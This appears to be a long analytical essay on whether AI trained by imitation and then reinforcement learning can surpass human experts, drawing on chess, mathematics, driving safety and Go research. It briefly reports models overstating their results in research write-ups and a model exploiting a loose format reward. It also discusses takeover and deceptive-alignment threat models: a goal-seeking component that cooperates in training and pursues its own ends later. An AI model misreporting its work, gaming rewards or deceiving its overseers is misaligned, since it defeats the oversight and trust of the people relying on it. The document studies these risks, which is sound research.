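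To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on human chess games from the website Lichess. The models were trained to predict the next token in the written record of moves and results, with no reinforcement learning, and were not given the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

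At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third didn't exceed its cap. The first model's improvement came mainly from a few positions. Low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder.

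Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's result to stronger players making less varied choices. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but a 1,500 player lacks knowledge that a 2,000 player has, and a vote among people who all lack that knowledge won't supply it. In positions common enough to measure, choices were most varied in the 1,000 dataset and least varied in the 1,500 dataset. This is only a correlation across three datasets, since nobody changed the variety of the games while holding skill fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

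### Drawing on specialists

The proof that plain imitation can't beat the best demonstrator assumes that everyone is equally likely to write about everything. On the internet, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose that a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer the reverse. On a test that is half law and half cryptography, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates that text will score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, without sampling at a low temperature. It beats both experts overall but is still worse than the lawyer at law.

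Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, state the condition for two people. On average over the test questions, the person who is more likely to write about a question must also be the one who answers it better. Cunningham had already considered what happens when this condition fails. He conjectured that if everyone wrote about everything, a machine would learn a blend of informed and uninformed opinion, and would do worse than the experts on the questions they know about. He thinks language models work so well because people mostly write about what they know. His account implies that models will give poor answers on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people most eager to write are badly informed.

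Abreu and colleagues tested this in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about it, some true and some false, and the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the text. Since the names were new, the model couldn't have learned the facts earlier.

In a first experiment, every expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts, the model got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. This repeats the chess result under ideal conditions.

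In a second experiment the experts had specialities, and each knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts. Abreu and colleagues controlled how closely the experts kept to their subjects, using

chance of writing a fact = αs + (1 − α),

where *s* is the expert's accuracy on that topic. At α = 1, an expert with 5% accuracy on a topic writes down only 5% of the facts that come up about it. At α = 0.8 this rises to 24%, most of it wrong. With enough experts who kept to their subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it got worse as α fell.

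Removing noise and choosing among specialists can each produce a system that answers more questions correctly than any individual. But both methods only pool what people already know, because the right answer to each question was already in the data. A system that did nothing else could outperform every general practitioner without discovering a new disease.

### Answers that nobody gave

Interpolation can produce an answer that isn't in the data. Cunningham illustrates this with three unknown quantities, and the example can be restated in terms of crop yields. Suppose that fertiliser and irrigation each change the yield of a field by a fixed amount. One farmer has recorded 15 tonnes from a field with both and 9 from a field with only irrigation. Another has recorded 15 tonnes from a field with both and 11 from a field with only fertiliser. Neither farmer knows what a field without fertiliser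 or irrigation would yield, but a machine trained on both farmers' notes can work out that it would yield 9 + 11 − 15 = 5 tonnes.

The answer is new, but it assumes that the two effects add up. If fertiliser did more good on irrigated land, the machine would be wrong. Interpolation goes beyond what any one person knows by inferring what follows from people's combined knowledge, and it is only as good as the assumption used to combine the parts. Cunningham suggested that a model might translate between two languages even if no living person speaks both, but in 2023 he knew of no confirmed case.

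Abreu and colleagues tested a similar kind of combination in their invented world. A question might ask which award a film's writer had won, when one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew which award that writer had won. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both halves. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it scored only 34% on questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut such as always naming the most common entity of the right type. More varied wording of the facts raised the score to 37%.

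When the model could first write down the writer's name and then the award, it scored over 60%. Writing out the step turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. The result supports Christiano's guess that copying human steps is often the more useful approach. It also shows that a model can have two people's knowledge and still fail to combine it. These two-fact puzzles are too narrow to show whether such combining extends to whole skills on unfamiliar tasks.

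Better priors could in principle let a machine outdo people, if they led it to a pattern people had missed. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, it may answer as an astronomer would and make the same mistake. If the user instead starts a record with "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may continue with the true position, because the observations in its training data followed the real cycle. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outdone people in this way.

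*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2024) gives a more general reason to think a model could outperform the people it imitates. A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can become more accurate than its teacher when it can't easily fit the teacher's mistakes without making other errors. Human mistakes with no simple pattern might disappear in the same way, but the model will probably keep mistakes that follow a simple rule, because those are easy to learn.

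Researchers have also used planetary motion to test what a predictor learns. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) introduces a test of how a trained model extrapolates from a little new information, which shows what regularities it has learned. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) recounts that a transformer trained on orbits predicted them very accurately, but Newton's gravitational forces did not appear in its internal representations, even after 20 billion tokens of training. Cunningham's hypothetical model would only have to predict where Venus will be, which it could do without Newton's law. But that law also applies to falling apples and rockets, which a model that has learned only the shapes of orbits can't be expected to handle. General competence requires this broader knowledge, which accurate prediction did not produce in this case.

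Cunningham's last mechanism uses knowledge that people have but can't put into words. Most people can tell whether a paragraph is persuasive, but few can write a persuasive one, and fewer can explain what makes it persuasive. A machine can learn to predict their judgements and then search for the paragraph they would rate highest. If a writer could include or leave out each of 20 features, the text could take just over a million forms. A computer could score them all, and the best might be better than anything a person has written.

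Cunningham's evidence is a text-summarising system whose summaries readers preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He warns that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the readers were judging. The system also learned from people's ratings through reinforcement learning. Imitation can produce the part of such a system that scores outputs, but the system finds outputs better than the demonstrations by trying candidates and keeping those that score well. The mathematical discoveries of current models are also hard to credit to imitation alone, because those models were trained with rewards too.

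## The view that imitation lays the ground and practice does the rest

Trying candidates and keeping the ones that score well only works if some of them are good, so many researchers hold a position between Sutton's and Yudkowsky's. They think imitation produces a policy that succeeds some of the time, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever the policy did when it succeeded. Leading laboratories train their models roughly this way.

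Patel made this argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), the month after Sutton had rejected it. By then, models trained with rewards had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications. Patel thinks reinforcement learning could not have got them there from a random start. He considers it a semantic question whether imitation supplies a model of the world or only a model of people. He compares the objection that it models only people to telling someone not to boil milk because people will drink it cold. He cares about whether imitation helps a system begin to learn from real outcomes.

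Patel took another comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had likened training text to fossil fuel. The supply is limited, but no society could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Patel expects that someone will eventually find a method that needs no human data and outperforms every system that used it, but he denies that this makes human data useless for building the first generally capable systems. Sutton's worry that developers get locked into human knowledge doesn't contradict this, since it is about what developers tend to do, not what is possible.

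### What a first success is worth

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training compares each score with the group's average. If one attempt in eight is right, the average is 1/8, so the right attempt is 7/8 above it and each wrong one is 1/8 below. Training makes the right attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common technique that discards both kinds of group.

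For a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | almost 100% |
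| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.05% |

A model that succeeds one time in ten gets something to learn from in more than half of its groups of attempts. If it succeeds one time in a million and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, it has to write ten billion tokens on average to succeed once.

Patel also argues that a reward at the end of an attempt gives the model only about one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens. A right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only when both results are equally likely, and less otherwise. At a success rate of one in ten it carries 0.47 bits on average, and at one in a million about 0.00002.

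A network with random weights would do far worse. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would produce a particular four-token answer about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

Patel also describes imitation as reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, because the model guesses a token and then finds out how good the guess was. The mathematics supports the comparison but also shows a large difference. Suppose the correct next token currently has probability p. A learner that guesses, and earns a reward of 1 only when it guesses correctly, gets a useful signal only a fraction p of the time, so

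average update from reward = p × update from cloning.

At p = 1/32,000, cloning gives an update 32,000 times as large, because the model is shown the right token and doesn't have to guess it first. This advantage is large at the start of training and mostly disappears once the model is often right.

### How much imitation practice needs

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, measured how early practice can begin. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens of text and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%, although some runs at that stage didn't improve at all. Copies that scored higher before reinforcement learning generally also scored higher after it.

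Reinforcement learning helped less on harder competition problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from practice. When they added 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning to the original model's pre-training, it gained much more from practice. At this small scale, the text a model had learned to imitate affected its gains from practice more than its size did.

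People don't have to write the example solutions, however. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, without fine-tuning it on human-written reasoning. After this first stage, the model solved 84.2% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, an American competition for school students. Tang and colleagues then collected the model's own correct solutions, kept the shortest for each problem, trimmed it, and fine-tuned the original base model to imitate the results. This raised the score to 88.1%.

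The same method can fail with another base model. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried it with Llama 3.2 on a card game, and every run failed. The base model's output rambled, so the marking program often couldn't find an answer in it. A round of fine-tuning fixed this by teaching the model a consistent format. But after too much fine-tuning, the model fit the training examples so closely that reinforcement learning couldn't recover its performance on altered tasks.

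### New rules for an old game

Chu and colleagues also compared practice with further imitation. In their card game, the model got four cards and had to write an equation that combined their numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left".

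Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

| Test on altered tasks | Shared starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values for face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Cards as images, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
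| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Further imitation made the model worse in every case. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably occurred because the model kept giving compass directions when the instructions called for relative ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) describes a similar pattern in following new combinations of familiar commands. When fine-tuned models went wrong, they often reproduced a structure from their training examples.

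These results are much stronger evidence against narrow imitation than against imitation in general. Every fine-tuning example followed a single rule, so nothing in the data showed the model that the rule could change. A model trained to imitate people playing under many rules might have done much better. The starting model's 80.8% on relative directions also came from imitation, mostly of ordinary text, and reinforcement learning added 11 points. Practice also taught something more specific than the headline comparison suggests, since the model received a checker's comments and could revise its answer. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning with one round of checking improved the score under the new rule by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten rounds.

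### New abilities or better odds

A model may score higher after practice because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now solves more reliably what it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by measuring each model's coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's many attempts is right.

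On a single attempt, the models trained with rewards beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models did better in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematical benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version did.

To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to 0.01%. The average score on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model now almost never solves B.

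Yue and colleagues concluded that practice through reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often but adds no new ones. They then looked at distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the written reasoning of a stronger one. After distillation, the small model solved a larger share of problems at least once, however many attempts it was given. In this experiment, imitation therefore extended what the model could do. However, the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, owed part of its own skill to reinforcement learning.

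One group of critics objected that coverage counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. But lucky guesses can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues, who had anticipated the problem, read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found sound reasoning for 24. They also saw the same reversal in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

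Chen and colleagues offer a better explanation. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't improve coverage. But most updates go to problems like this, and they keep concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In one run, training from the fifth pass through the problems to the twentieth raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, coverage rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

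They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although the model lost more problems than it gained. The gains are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. The base model could probably already solve some of these problems on rare attempts.

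Bansal and colleagues attribute the fall in coverage to the fine-tuning that normally comes before reinforcement learning. Coverage fell when they fine-tuned first, but when they skipped that step, reinforcement learning improved both coverage and the single-attempt score. However, they measured coverage over only 32 attempts, and Yue's mathematical models had also gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Their explanation may therefore be right for small models early in training without explaining Yue's result.

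### Longer practice, and more of it

The amount of practice matters as well. Liu and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 attempts at each problem. More training with 16 attempts eventually made it worse, but with 512 attempts it began improving again. According to their analysis, rewarding a correct attempt or penalising a wrong one always shifts probability towards correct answers, but correct answers that the model didn't try can lose probability as a side effect. More attempts leave fewer correct answers untried. Yue and colleagues had gone only from 8 attempts to 32, which helped slightly but not enough to overtake the base model.

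Tang and colleagues tracked, through early training, the share of problems their trillion-parameter model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. This share rose at first and then levelled off, while single-attempt scores kept improving. They describe an early phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening. On this account, each side of the dispute would be right about a different phase.

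In experiments on small models, training still seems mostly to sharpen abilities the model already has. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 stages of training on grade-school problems. Its first-attempt score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but it could solve nearly all of them from the start. They also measured how well its internal activity distinguished sound reasoning from reasoning with planted mistakes, which hardly changed during training.

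Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) give the clearest account of the mechanism in *Select and Improve*. They invented a form of arithmetic with scrambled symbols, so that a small model couldn't rely on what it already knew. In some problems the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The natural method is to work forwards on the first type and backwards on the second. They trained three models to imitate demonstrations, one with only forward working, one with only backward working, and one with a random mixture. After this training, all three solved about 80% of short problems.

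The models' results then diverged during reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model that had seen both methods reached 95% or more, mainly because it learned which one to use for which problem. Practice also made the methods more reliable, provided the practice problems were harder than the demonstrations, but it never produced the method that a model's demonstrations had left out.

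*OMEGA* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning greatly improved individual mathematical skills, but scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, a 2025 study of a number puzzle, reports more encouraging results. Models succeeded on larger puzzles and on arrangements of steps that were not in their training. Practice seems to teach models to reuse known steps in a new order more often than it teaches them to find a new kind of step.

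*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) states in general terms the sceptical theory that ordinary reinforcement learning, without outside help, can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a literal sense it contains every proof. AlphaGo Zero's random network also gave some probability to every move it later won with, and nobody would say it already knew how to play Go. If practice turns a one-in-a-billion success into a reliable one, most people would call that a new ability.

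Practice fails when successes are too rare to find, and how rare is too rare depends on how many attempts the developer can run and on whether easier problems lead up to the hard one. Most published comparisons used small models and modest budgets, so they probably understate what the largest laboratories can get from practice.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their leading models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and in late 2026 such models solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the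 approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

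OpenAI's results were broader and involved less human guidance. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, as the Xena Project (November 2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

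These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system trained on human writing can only return what people already know. They are also the kind of result that is easiest to get when a program can check the answers. A program that recognises a correct proof can supply the reward during training and pick out the successes afterwards. A model that is right one time in ten will find at least one correct proof in 50 attempts 99.5% of the time, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, the user has 50 answers, about 45 of them wrong. Taking the most common answer may help if the mistakes vary, but it won't help much with a long proof that the model writes differently each time.

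A checker such as Lean also helps within a single attempt. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-million chance of getting each line of a 17-million-line proof wrong, and never fixed its errors. It would get the whole proof right about once in 24 million attempts. Lean shows where a proof fails, so a model can repair the faulty step and continue.

### Work that no program can mark

Most jobs have no automatic checker like Lean. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as confined to areas such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes going back to demonstrations for reasoning tasks without a checker. Developers can also use another model as the judge, as Tang and colleagues did when their problems became too varied for a simple rule, but that judge still had a reference answer to compare with. A business plan or a new research idea has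 no reference answer, and a judge without one may reward an argument that only sounds convincing.

Even a small gap in a reward can distort training. When Tang and colleagues compared two versions of their format reward on a smaller model, the model trained with the looser version learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. They found this by reading the output, where garbled text is easy to spot, but plausible, empty analysis would have been much harder to notice.

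Two 2026 tests of AI research suggest how much this matters. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2%, after thousands of dollars of experiments. The two models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores don't show whether they were any better at inventing one.

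In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are very few, but the theory would predict this split between engineering and research. A program can check whether code runs, but deciding whether an experiment answers the question takes judgement, which is much harder to turn into a reward.

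Epoch's task had a measurable result, so a missing checker can't be the only reason. But each measurement meant training a model, which took far more compute than attempting a proof. The table of success rates applies here too. If a good idea comes once in a thousand attempts and the agent can make only eight, it will almost always fail, even if it can recognise the idea perfectly. This fits Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the empirical world.

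It is hard to say how much imitation contributed to the proofs, since no one has trained a comparable model without it. Imitation supplied the language, the known mathematics and a first policy good enough to earn rewards, and the arithmetic above suggests that practice could hardly have begun without it. Yet a base model alone would be very unlikely to produce the Riemann proof in any practical number of attempts. People also chose the problems, built the checker and, in Alpöge's case, steered the work. Patel grants Sutton a version of this point, calling the settings in which language models practise "human furnished playgrounds", built to teach skills that people have already picked out.

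## The view that success in typical cases says little about rare ones

Training environments designed by people leave out whatever their designers didn't think of, and so do collections of demonstrations. Some researchers see these omissions as the main obstacle to general competence. They think a system can do well in nearly every situation it meets but lack what people rely on when something strange happens, and that its good record would be little evidence either way.

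### Closed worlds and open ones

Chess programs overcame special cases through sheer computing power. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the roboticist Rodney Brooks says this worked because chess is a closed world, where no unexpected piece can turn up on the board. Roads are an open world, where a driver may meet a tornado, a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam, and people deal with such things using abilities that have nothing to do with driving. Brooks argues that a system without those abilities needs separate training for each of a million rare events. He adds that observers tend to miss this gap because they assume the machine, like a person who could do the same task, is competent at much else.

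In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces the problem to how neural networks generalise. He discusses a car crash involving an overturned double trailer. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on self-driving car safety, had explained that the car's system had never trained on pictures of one, whereas a person would have seen something big in the road. Marcus wants the decision to follow from an abstract rule, "don't run into big things", that applies whichever way up the trailer is. In his experiments in the 1990s, small networks generalised a little but went systematically wrong far from their training examples.

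Marcus also told Communications of the ACM that approximating a function is different from learning it. This difference can go undetected when a cloned policy is trained. Two policies may agree on every recorded scene, and so have identical log loss, even though one has learned the rule and the other matches familiar shapes.

Brooks and Marcus drew broader conclusions than the evidence now supports. Brooks wrote that language models cannot reason at all, and Marcus expected them to keep struggling with high-level reasoning in unusual circumstances. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 show that models trained by imitation and then reward can reason far beyond what anyone had written down. But those models could make many attempts and had a checker to find their mistakes, while a car has only one chance to respond correctly to the trailer. The sceptics' statistical argument, that success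 in typical cases is weak evidence of success in rare ones, has lasted better because it doesn't depend on any claim about what networks can never do.

### What a clean test record rules out

A policy that fails in 1 situation in 10,000 is 99.99% accurate, and it fails about 100 times in a million decisions. Someone who tests it in 1,000 situations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

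upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is −log 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. If the failure rate were any higher, a test of this length would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible | Failures at that rate in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

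Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data for its clients, told Tech Brew (2026) that a lot of executives would be comfortable with 99.9%, but that many traditional carmakers have learned the bar is closer to 99.997%. The failure rate at 99.9% is 33 times the rate at 99.997%. Supporting the higher figure takes 100,000 trials without a failure, compared with 3,000 for the lower one. Neither percentage means much unless we know whether it refers to miles, journeys or decisions.

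The bound also assumes that the system stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a message to an engineers' mailing list, Les Chambers argued that changing a line of code or a single network parameter invalidates any safety claim based on earlier operating hours. This seems too strict as a practical rule, since most small changes leave most behaviour unchanged. But a developer who retrains after each failure can't simply add the old trials to the new ones when calculating the bound.

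### Fixing what turns up

Testing finds some failures, and developers can fix them, but how much this helps depends on how many different kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined a vehicle that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and compared two ways this could happen.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing will show every kind about ten times, and engineers may be able to fix them all. Suppose instead there are 100,000 kinds, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles. The same billion miles will show only about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

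In both cases the testers meet about 1,000 surprises, so they can't use the total to tell the cases apart, but they can count repeats. With 100 kinds of surprise, about 900 will be repeats, and with 100,000 kinds only about five will be. If nearly every failure is still new after a long test, most of the danger is still undiscovered.

Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail, in which events that are individually very rare together make up a large share of the risk. In 2018 he suggested, with a question mark, that the real world is like this. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) treats a heavy tail as what anyone should expect on open roads, partly because ordinary things combine in unusual ways. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then drive on. If the person is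 a road worker holding up the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. The training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but possibly not this arrangement of them.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues more generally that a world with many dimensions has exponentially many corner cases, and that patching one doesn't fix the others. Thirty yes-or-no features already give more than a billion combinations. The weak step is assuming that each combination needs its own patch. Someone who understands why the worker is holding the sign doesn't need another lesson for a worker in the rain. The number of corner cases therefore matters much less if a policy has learned rules that each cover many of them.

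The problem is worse when the rare cases are severe. In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, a book extract published in Nautilus in 2017, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a trillion numbers, most of them tiny, with an average of 100,000. A thousand numbers of about 100 trillion each account for nearly all of that average. A sample of a billion numbers has a 37% chance of including none of the thousand, and in Levesque's example the estimated average then settles at 10,000. If each number stood for a year's deaths from some new technology, such a sample would make the technology look safer than the roads, which killed about 36,000 people a year in the United States when he wrote, even though its true average would be almost three times as high as the road toll.

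### Close to people on average

An imitator might seem to avoid some of this problem, since a good copy of a person should behave like a person in rare cases too. Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to argue that an advanced imitator probably won't take control of humanity and then let it die out. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, while an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

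Whether that follows depends on what "well" means. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the amount by which the imitator's average log loss exceeds the lowest average any predictor could reach. In the amber-light example, the lowest possible loss over ten scenes was 3.25, and a policy that braked 99% of the time had a loss of 4.70. Its divergence from the driver was therefore about 0.145 per scene. Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a limit on behaviour:

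largest difference in the probability of any event ≤ √(divergence / 2)

For an imitator with a divergence of only 0.0002, the limit is √0.0001, or 1%. This inequality alone would allow the imitator to do something up to 1% of the time that a person does once in a million times.

A direct calculation gives a tighter limit for actions people almost never take. If an imitator gives probability q to an action no person takes, it has only 1 − q left for everything people do. This adds at least −log(1 − q) to its average loss, or about q when q is small. An imitator with a divergence of 0.0002 can therefore take the action at most about once in 5,000 decisions. This limit is much lower than 1%, but still about 200 times the human rate of one in a million.

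The divergence is also an average over situations, so it can be small even if the imitator departs greatly from human behaviour in one of them. An imitator could copy people perfectly in 9,999 situations out of 10,000 and have a divergence of 2 in the last one, for an average of 0.0002. In that last situation, it could do something no person would do 86% of the time. The average guarantees nothing outside the training distribution, because nobody has measured the loss there.

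A close match on average therefore doesn't prove Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, but the conclusion may still be right. Taking control of humanity would need a long series of departures from human behaviour that all serve the same end, and random errors won't produce one. The danger would be a systematic departure in particular circumstances. Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper on six proposals for how an imitator could cause extinction, and they reject all six.

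The AI researcher David Krueger suggests that a network might learn to achieve a goal as well as possible, rather than as a person would, because that is the simpler idea. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a model which acts like a person in most contexts but plans perfectly in a few special ones would be a strangely complicated way to do so.

They adapt another proposal from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which a goal-seeking part of the network cooperates during training so that it can pursue its own ends later. They reply that during training this part would only approve a prediction of human behaviour that another part had computed. A constant could do the same, so training should tend to replace the goal-seeking part with something simpler or more useful. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive.

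These replies are plausible, but they depend on a preference for simple explanations, and the strength of that preference in a real network is hard to judge. Cohen and Hutter's opening premise is also limited, because the records contain no person who could run as thousands of copies at once, so they are poor evidence of what a person would do in that position. And the argument covers only systems designed to resemble people, not the leading models of 2026, which developers have also trained to earn rewards.

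### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Learning without human examples doesn't remove rare failures either. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to human amateurs. It won by leading KataGo into positions where a large ring of KataGo's stones could be captured. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

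Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They examined versions of KataGo that had trained on examples of the attack, ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve, and built a program with a different kind of network. New adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of its games against the defender at a moderate search setting, although it had used less than 5% of the defender's training compute. More search made that attack less effective.

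Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose a mistake both sides share. If so, the weakness comes from narrow experience, which can affect both imitation and reinforcement learning. The result also counts against a sharp division between closed and open worlds, since Go has fixed rules and no surprises, yet KataGo's enormous skill and search still left it with a weakness that amateurs can learn to avoid.

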